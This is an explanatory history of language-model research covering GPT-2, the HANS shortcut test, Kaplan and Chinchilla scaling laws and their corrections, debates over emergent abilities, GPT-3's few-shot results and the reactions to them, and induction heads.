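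"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" (2019) describes four models trained on WebText, a collection built to provide varied text of reasonable quality, since much of a general web crawl was unintelligible. WebText came from the pages behind 45 million links that Reddit users had posted and that had received at least three "karma", a score based on other users' votes. After duplicates were removed, it contained about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. It excluded Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it. The largest model, GPT-2, had 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters and a context window of 1,024 tokens.

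The researchers then tested the models without changing any parameters. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article and let the model continue. For translation and factual questions, the prompt also included a few solved examples, a technique that the GPT-3 paper later explored much more extensively.

| Test | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2% | 59.2%, best earlier system |
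| Missing nouns in children's books | 93.3% | 85.7%, best earlier system |
| Ambiguous references (Winograd schemas) | 70.7% | 50%, guessing |
| Questions about a document (CoQA), F1 | 55 | 89, humans |
| News summaries, average ROUGE | 21.4 | 21.0, three random sentences |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 33.5, best system trained without paired translations |
| Factual questions | 4.1% | 30–50%, systems that search documents |

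GPT-2 did best on tests that resemble its training. It set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. The exception was a dataset whose sentences were in shuffled order, which removes most of the useful context. When answering questions about a document, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples.

GPT-2's summaries were hardly better than three sentences picked at random, and much worse than the first three sentences, which scored 31.6. Without the prompt "TL;DR:", GPT-2's score dropped to 15.0. It scored only 5 BLEU when translating from English to French, slightly below a system that substituted words one by one. The researchers were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had tried to remove non-English pages from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

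The smallest of the four models answered no more than 1% of factual questions correctly, which was no better than a baseline that gave the most common answer for each type of question. GPT-2, the largest, answered about five times as many correctly. Radford and colleagues concluded that its performance without task training was still far from usable. The result was promising because performance improved with size and even GPT-2 had not yet fully fitted its training data. Memorised test passages explain little of GPT-2's performance. After the researchers removed every LAMBADA example that overlapped with the training data, accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

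GPT-2 also became known for how OpenAI released it. According to the online paper notes *GPT-2*, OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it would withhold the full model because it worried about fake news, spam and impersonation. It published the smallest model first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and objected that outsiders could not check its results. The lack of strong evidence does not settle the dispute, because one would expect it whether the caution had worked or been unnecessary.

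### The HANS test

High benchmark scores do not show how a model arrives at its answers. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models fine-tuned on MNLI might be using a shortcut, assuming that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all of the second's words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. Among MNLI training pairs with complete word overlap, the shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 and the wrong one for 261, an accuracy of 89%.

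Their test, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. It covers the overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it. Under one, a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". Under the other, it implies any complete clause inside it, even one that begins with "if". The second sentence does follow from the first in half the pairs, so a model that always uses the shortcut gets 100% on those pairs and 0% on the rest.

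The smaller BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's test set. On HANS, it was right on about 97% of the pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and 12% of those where it does not. When the two sentences differed only by swapping subject and object, it scored 0%. Three older networks without BERT's pretraining mostly did worse. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS and crowdworkers averaged 76%, but the crowdworkers did about equally well on both kinds of pair.

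The cause was mainly the fine-tuning data. BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require it to identify the subject. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training set, BERT's score on HANS rose to nearly 100%. It learned less when they left some templates out of the added data. After training on passive examples in which the second sentence did not follow from the first, it scored 0% on new passive examples in which it did, so it had apparently replaced one shortcut with another. HANS therefore shows that a high score after fine-tuning can come from a shortcut, but it does not show that BERT learned nothing about grammar in pretraining.

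Ordinary fine-tuning still produces the same failure. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 52% on HANS overall, but only about 10% on the pairs where word overlap is misleading. Training that counteracted shortcuts found by an automated search raised the score on those pairs to 54%, though results varied widely between runs.

Larger models do better, but unevenly. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 600 HANS pairs, with eight MNLI examples in the prompt. The GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 versions below had further training on human demonstrations and highly rated answers.

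| Model | Second sentence follows | It does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned (2019) | 97% | 12% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72% | 91% |
| PaLM | 98% | 60% |
| Llama 2 | 94% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 64% |

GPT-4's average of about 80% is slightly above the crowdworkers' average, but its errors still tend to follow the shortcut. Size does not explain the pattern, since the GPT-3.5 model did better than GPT-4 on the misleading pairs. Asking for written reasoning lowered GPT-4's score on those pairs to 58%. These results date from 2023 and depend on the prompt, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that developers had almost stopped reporting tests of this kind.

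*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports a related experiment on newer models, which removed all the nouns from MNLI questions. This should make many of them impossible to answer reliably, yet GPT-4o kept 56% of its advantage over guessing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. On ANLI, a dataset of questions written to fool earlier models, the three models kept only 23% to 26%. Some of the remaining advantage may be legitimate, since verbs and negations also carry meaning, but part of a high MNLI score probably still comes from superficial cues or memorised questions.

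### Why next-token prediction prevailed

Next-token prediction became the main approach largely because it produces a model that can write. A user can describe almost any task in words and get a written answer, whereas BERT needs labelled examples and an extra layer for each new task. Each training text also provides more predictions to learn from, because the model predicts every token, while BERT predicts only 15% of them. GPT-2 showed that these models learned to do tasks as they grew larger, and in 2020 GPT-3 made fine-tuning unnecessary for many uses.

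BERT's method was competitive with next-token prediction on the tasks it was designed for. Madaan and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter next-token model from scratch and tested it with four examples in the prompt. On ANLI, it needed about 500 billion tokens of training to outperform a fine-tuned BERT, which is hundreds of times smaller.

Encoders like BERT remain useful in 2025 and 2026 when the output needed is a label or a vector. Companies use them to filter content, find names in documents and sort messages. Search systems use them to convert each document into a vector in advance, so answering a query requires only computing one new vector and quickly comparing it with the stored ones. ModernBERT, released in December 2024, updated the design for these uses with rotary position embeddings and a context window of 8,192 tokens, 16 times BERT's.

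## Scaling laws and abilities that appear with size, from 2020

GPT-2's results improved with size, which raised the question of how much better a larger model would be. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trains on. OpenAI published an influential set for language models in January 2020, and DeepMind corrected them in 2022. The formulas predict loss well, but predicting which tasks a model can do has proved much harder.

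### Loss as a power law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They varied the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the training compute C. As long as the other two were not holding the model back, loss fell as a power law in each:

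L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L ∝ 1 / C^0.050

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or 500 million. Ten times as much compute, used well, lowers the loss by about 11%. Each equal improvement therefore takes more compute than the last, but the trend in compute held over eight orders of magnitude without levelling off.

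The shape of the network mattered much less. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. Recurrent networks did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of the context window but fell behind on later ones.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute, C, must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about 5.4 times larger but train on only 1.9 times as much text, stopping well before the loss levels off. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. Their advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. By early 2022 the largest standard transformer had 530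 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but had trained on slightly less text.

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the power laws held and pointed out that the laws could not all hold forever. At a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis at DeepMind with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They used three methods to estimate the best division of compute between model size and training data. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes on each, and found the size with the lowest loss. The best model size grew as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, compared with Kaplan and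 colleagues' 0.73. Parameters and training tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of about 3 for ten times the compute.

The third method fitted a formula to all the runs:

L = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because no one can predict the next word perfectly. The second term is the loss added by limiting the number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limiting the training text.

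Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice against Gopher, DeepMind's own model of 2021. They trained a model called Chinchilla with a quarter of the parameters on more than four times as much text. The formula gives these predictions:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
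| Operations (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Even infinitely many parameters would have lowered Gopher's loss by only 0.05, while its limited training text added 0.25. Chinchilla used slightly more compute, but this explains little of the difference in loss between the two models. With as much compute as Chinchilla, Gopher could have trained on 350 billion tokens, and the formula would still predict a loss of 1.98.

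Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by many researchers, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It also beat GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter model on nearly every test. The comparison with Gopher was imperfect because Chinchilla used a better version of the training algorithm, which also lowered loss in smaller trials, and the study had only these two models at full scale. But Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher at a quarter of its size, when the old advice implied it would do worse. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times what GPT-3 had received.

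### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers usually lower this rate gradually during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, including those they evaluated early. Later experiments found that the choice of schedule made little difference.

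Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then removed its causes one at a time. On one dataset, they started with an exponent of 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before correcting for batch size, the amount of text processed between adjustments to the network. Counting the computation in the network's last layer, which the older paper had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero, lowered it to 0.60, because the original warm-up was so long that small models needed extra text just to get through it. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, gave 0.57. Choosing the batch size and other training settings separately for each model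 size gave 0.50, even with a constant learning rate after the warm-up.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) concluded that most of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues excluded embedding parameters when measuring model size. These parameters store a vector for each token in the vocabulary and, in some models, each position. They are a negligible part of a large model but about half of one with 20 million parameters. As models grow, the count without them therefore rises faster than the total, which exaggerates how quickly model size should increase with compute. When Pearce and Song applied Kaplan and colleagues' way of counting to Chinchilla's formula, over the range of sizes Kaplan and colleagues had studied, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78.

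The two explanations overlap, since both involve parameters that matter mainly in small models. Under both, the Chinchilla recommendation was right, and Kaplan and colleagues had extrapolated from models too small to represent large ones.

### Errors in Chinchilla's formula

The formula published with Chinchilla had a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in one of the original charts, and found that the formula fitted them badly. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20, which their other two methods supported.

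There were two causes. Rounding the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the penalty for limited text about 13% too large for a typical dataset. The program that fitted the constants had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors of the runs instead of adding them. Stopping early also made the result look far too certain. A margin of error as narrow as the one published for the exponent would have required around 600,000 training runs.

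The corrected formula is:

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's advantage is about half as large as the original formula implied. It gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods.

Later work has mostly supported this ratio but found problems with the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refitted the data and found that the ratio hardly changed. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a small neural network fitted the original results better than the formula but led to similar recommended model sizes. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) found biases in the method based on fixed compute budgets, which many other researchers have copied. These biases matter most when the exponents for parameters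 and text differ more than Chinchilla's do, so the method is less reliable for other kinds of model than it was for Chinchilla.

### Training smaller models for longer

Chinchilla's ratio of twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. But that budget doesn't include the compute needed to run the model after training, which is about two operations per parameter for every token processed or generated. A company with many users can therefore save money by training a smaller model on more tokens per parameter.

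Under the corrected formula, for example, a model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, could reach the same loss with about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more computation, but processing each token afterward would take half as much. Its total computation would therefore fall below Chinchilla's after it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens. A service that processed 100 billion tokens a day would reach that point in less than a month.

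Meta went much further with Llama 3, released in April 2024, training the 8-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Such models are consistent with Chinchilla's result, which considers only training compute, because their developers also want to reduce the compute needed to run the model.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

A developer who can predict a model's loss still does not know what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over every token in a text, so a model might improve greatly at arithmetic while its loss barely changes. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress in loss could hide qualitative changes in ability.

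In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a test of short sums and multiplications, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task. Some techniques showed the same pattern, such as asking models to write out their reasoning, which helped only those with roughly 100 billion parameters.

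Another case was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers thought its left-to-right design might be the cause and suggested training a large model that could use context on both sides, as BERT does. But Google's PaLM, which is also a left-to-right model, did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters. If abilities do appear this way, tests on small models can't rule out a useful or dangerous new ability in a larger one.

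Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task requires a ten-token answer and gives no credit unless every token is right. If the errors are independent and each token is right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. In this invented example, the loss per token halves each time the model becomes ten times larger:

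| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Average wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.60 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 100 million | 0.80 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

On a test of 100 questions, the two smallest models would almost certainly score zero, and the third would get about two right. A chart of whole-answer scores would be nearly flat up to a billion parameters and then rise steeply, even though the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily as the models grow.

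Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they scored GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition by the number of wrong digits, the jumps disappeared. Tests with many more questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance on whole answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave a multiple-choice answer full credit if the model's first choice was right and none otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough score.

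### What the scoring argument leaves open

The two sides disagree more about terminology than about the data. Wei and colleagues had already noted that scoring by exact match could disguise gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved even among small models that still scored no better than chance. But they argued that this did not let them predict when scores would rise or explain why the individual steps of a long solution started to improve.

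The first objection still has force. The example above is predictable only because the table starts with the loss per token for that task, which a developer would have to measure and extrapolate. Finding a smooth measure after the large model exists is much easier than choosing one beforehand. Strict scoring is also often appropriate. A bank transfer with one wrong digit is useless, so a sudden rise in fully correct answers can matter in practice even if the underlying improvement was gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues give good reason to doubt that models change abruptly at some size, but their argument does not make new abilities easy to predict.

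Later findings are mixed. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), task accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers hold other conditions constant. The relationship is much less regular when those conditions vary, partly because training after pretraining brings out different abilities in models that used similar compute. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that realistic changes to the training data, task or experimental set-up could change the form of the relationship between loss and task scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), reviewing such work, reports that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably and that better scoring rules reduced the irregularities but did not eliminate them.

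The same review describes a more encouraging result from 2025, that models with the same pretraining data and equal loss have about the same abilities, even when they differ in size and architecture. Loss is therefore a good guide for comparing models within one project, but a much less reliable one for comparing models from companies that train on different text. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) suggests this is partly because average loss weights every token equally, although some tokens matter far more than others for a given task.

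In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) question whether a jump in scores is the right evidence of emergence. They take the term from the study of complex systems, where it means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. Evidence of emergence in a language model would then have to come from inside the model, for instance from a new and more compact way of representing a problem. Test scores alone would not be enough to decide the question, whether they rise suddenly or smoothly.

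### The "Bitter Lesson"

Many people took the success of ever larger models as confirmation of a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). It argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997 through massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, and in speech recognition, statistical methods displaced hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton attributed this pattern to the falling cost of computation. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off, and work on it delays the more general approach. The lesson was bitter because researchers had to abandon ideas they were attached to.

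Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" predates the scaling laws and does not mention language models, but later writers readily applied it to them. In *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, Cook describes finding the essay through articles titled "GPT-4: The Bitterer Lesson" and "Grok 3: Another Win For The Bitter Lesson".

The scaling results support much of Sutton's argument. Kaplan and colleagues found that compute mattered far more than a transformer's shape, and PaLM passed the word-meaning test because it was larger, without the new design others had proposed. But the choice of a transformer over a recurrent network still mattered, and Chinchilla beat a model four times its size because its developers divided the same compute better between model size and training data.

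Language models only partly fit the broader ideal of Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which called for systems that can make discoveries as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered". Nobody writes grammar rules into a language model, but pretraining gives it a huge amount of what people have already discovered and written down. By the Chinchilla paper's estimate, ten times the compute calls for about three times as much text, and the supply of human writing doesn't grow just because processors get cheaper.

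## GPT-3 and learning from examples in the prompt, from 2020

GPT-2 could do some tasks without fine-tuning, but mostly badly. In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, and tested it by putting solved examples in the prompt. On a few benchmarks it matched or beat systems trained on thousands of examples of the task. GPT-3 had been trained only to predict the next token, and researchers still disagree about how such a model learns from a prompt.

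### Testing GPT-3 without fine-tuning

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) responded to a drawback of GPT and BERT. Those models needed a new labelled dataset for every task, but people usually need only an instruction or a couple of examples. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can also teach a model shortcuts, and the paper cited the HANS study as evidence.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest of which is called GPT-3. The design was almost the same as GPT-2's, except that some layers limited attention to nearby tokens. About 60% of the training text came from a quality-filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest came from books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit. Training sampled the better sources more often, covering Wikipedia 3.4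 times but less than half of the crawl.

Brown and colleagues tested each model in three ways. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt contains as many as fit in the context window of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100. One of their tests was a word puzzle in which some letters have moved from the front of a word to the end. A few-shot prompt for it could look like this (the examples are invented):

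```
Put the letters back in order.
rdenga = garden
ndowwi = window
idgebr = bridge
ketpoc =
```

The model continues the text, and "pocket" counts as correct. Its parameters stay the same, so nothing it learns from one prompt carries over to the next. For multiple-choice questions, a program calculated the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation and chose the most probable, usually after adjusting for length.

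### Results with and without examples

Scores in the table are accuracy in per cent unless another measure is given. All the earlier systems except the one for LAMBADA were trained on data for the task.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
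| French to English, BLEU | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to Romanian, BLEU | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| Questions about a document (CoQA), F1 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Detailed factual questions (Natural Questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Reading questions that involve numbers (DROP), F1 | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| High-school reading exams (RACE) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

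The trivia result is impressive because the earlier system could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had only the information stored in its parameters. The French result is less impressive because Brown and colleagues doubted that 35.0 was the best score anyone had achieved.

LAMBADA shows one way examples help. The missing word always ends a sentence, but without examples the prompt doesn't indicate this, so a language model gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. A few passages with a blank at the end, each followed by one word, make the format clear. With only one example, GPT-3 did worse than with none.

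On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 was weakest at comparing two pieces of text. It failed the word-meaning test that PaLM later passed, and it did only slightly better than chance on much of ANLI.

A bug in the filter left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues compared scores on questions that overlapped with the training data and questions that didn't, and found little difference on most tests. They marked the doubtful results or left them out.

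They also tested arithmetic, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*:

| Problem | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 2-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 |
| 3-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 |
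| 4-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| 4-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 |
| 5-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| 5-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |

Memorised sums explain little of GPT-3's arithmetic ability. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems and 2 of the subtraction problems. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that GPT-3 was calculating, but incorrectly. But its accuracy on addition fell from 100% with two-digit numbers to 9% with five-digit numbers, so it had not learned a method that works for addition in general.

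The word puzzles are better evidence of learning from the prompt, because ordinary text contains few of them. On the puzzle shown above, GPT-3 scored 4% with no examples, 22% with one and 38% with a hundred. When asked to remove punctuation inserted between the letters of a word, it scored 8%, 45% and 67%. GPT-3 could not spell words backwards. These tasks are awkward for a model that reads text as tokens, because it has to work out which letters each token contains.

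GPT-3's fluency attracted more public attention than its scores. About 80 people in the United States tried to tell its 200-word news articles from real ones and were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 86% of the time when a deliberately bad model wrote the fake articles.

### Reactions in 2020

GPT-3 changed the mind of the writer Gwern Branwen, who had thought that the gains from size were already starting to fade. His essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that simple networks become intelligent when they train on enough varied data with enough computation. A network can memorise a few sums, but not every sum on the internet, so at some point learning to add becomes the more efficient way to predict the text. He thought GPT-3 had learned to learn from examples for the same reason. GPT-3's results fit this explanation but do not test it directly. Gwern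 also doubted that many organisations would change their plans, let alone start an "arms race", but several companies had built larger models within two years.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) called the paper disappointing and GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". He noted that GPT-3's SuperGLUE scores improved with the first example and then stayed nearly flat, so he saw little sign of learning within a prompt. He also asked why anyone who could add would need 50 examples of addition. If the examples only tell the model which task to do, one or two should be enough. Two-digit addition fits his argument, since the first example brought nearly all the improvement. Four-digit addition fits less well, because accuracy rose from 14% with one example to 26% with more. He was most impressed by a test the paper barely discussed, in which GPT-3 read definitions of invented words and used them sensibly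 in sentences. Brown and colleagues had tried it only a handful of times.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, long-standing critics of neural networks, argued in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* that the model learned correlations between words and nothing about the world. They gave it short story openings to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's suit is stained, and GPT-3 has the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court.

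OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague ran the tests for them. Their article presented only failures, but *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports the full 2020 results as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. These results are good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable but weaker evidence that it understood nothing, since it is hard to see how word correlations alone would get nearly half of such varied problems right.

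The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. GPT-3 got the juice question right when the prompt introduced it as a question about whether mixtures were dangerous. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a LessWrong user presented earlier test questions as an interview with Stephen Hawking, who "answers your questions clearly and correctly", and GPT-3 handled all of them well. Others found that it could solve some problems by working through them step by step. Marcus and Davis replied that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. That is a serious objection to relying on GPT-3, but it does not show that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge.

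In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the published failures on a newer version of GPT-3, which got four right. Davis and Marcus pointed out that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but not decline. When they reran 80 of their examples, the success rate rose only from 45% to 50%, although the errors were less bizarre. They graded strictly. For example, they failed an answer that sensibly suggested asking a waiter for a spoon but added that one might ask for a fork.

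The research community accepted GPT-3 fairly quickly. NeurIPS named *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* an outstanding paper of 2020, although Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the first response had been "much scoffing".

### Induction heads

GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt is usually called in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed a mechanism for much of it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

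They illustrate it with the opening of *Harry Potter*, which repeats the name "Dursleys". The model reads "The Dursleys" as four tokens, "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the name has already appeared once and the text has now reached "The D urs" again:

1. When the model processed the first "leys", a head in an early layer attended to the token before it and added a record of that token to its vector. The vector for "leys" now also contains the information "preceded by urs".
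2. At the second "urs", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches any token preceded by "urs". The key of the first "leys" fits, so that token gets most of the weight.
3. The head copies the value of "leys" forward, which raises the probability that the next token is "leys".

The head in the later layer is the induction head. It needs the earlier head because its keys must contain information about the preceding token, so an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form the circuit. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training. It also causes mistakes. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", a model with induction heads was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

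Olsson and colleagues suggested that larger models contain looser versions of induction heads, which match tokens that are similar in meaning or role. In a list of English words and their French translations, such a head could find the earlier word pairs and help the model continue the pattern.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models did not form these heads, and their in-context learning improved much less.

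Induction heads and better in-context learning may appear together because they have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the network so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token, which lets a single layer form an induction head. One-layer models then improved at in-context learning, which they had not done before, and deeper models improved earlier in training than they had without the change.

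They also did ablations, removing part of a network and measuring the effect. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They had no ablations for their largest models, so the evidence for those was mainly correlational.

### Recognising a task or learning a new one

Induction heads explain how a model can copy a pattern, but not whether examples teach it anything new. Brown and colleagues raised this question about GPT-3. They thought its ability to translate must come from pretraining, while it more likely learned to solve the word puzzles from the prompt.

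An early view, as *Context Collapse* (2026) describes it, was that pretraining gives a model patterns for many tasks and the examples let it reuse them. Xie and colleagues gave this a mathematical form in 2021. Each training document has a hidden topic or format, and a model that predicts well has to infer it from the text so far. A few-shot prompt then works like a document whose hidden topic is the task:

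P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all the tasks the model has learned. If the right task starts with a probability of 1% and each example is ten times as likely under that task as under the alternatives, the task's probability rises to about 50% after two examples and 99% after four. The numbers are invented, but they show why a few examples might help a lot and further ones very little, as nostalgebraist observed. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text with hidden topics, and the networks learned from examples in the prompt.

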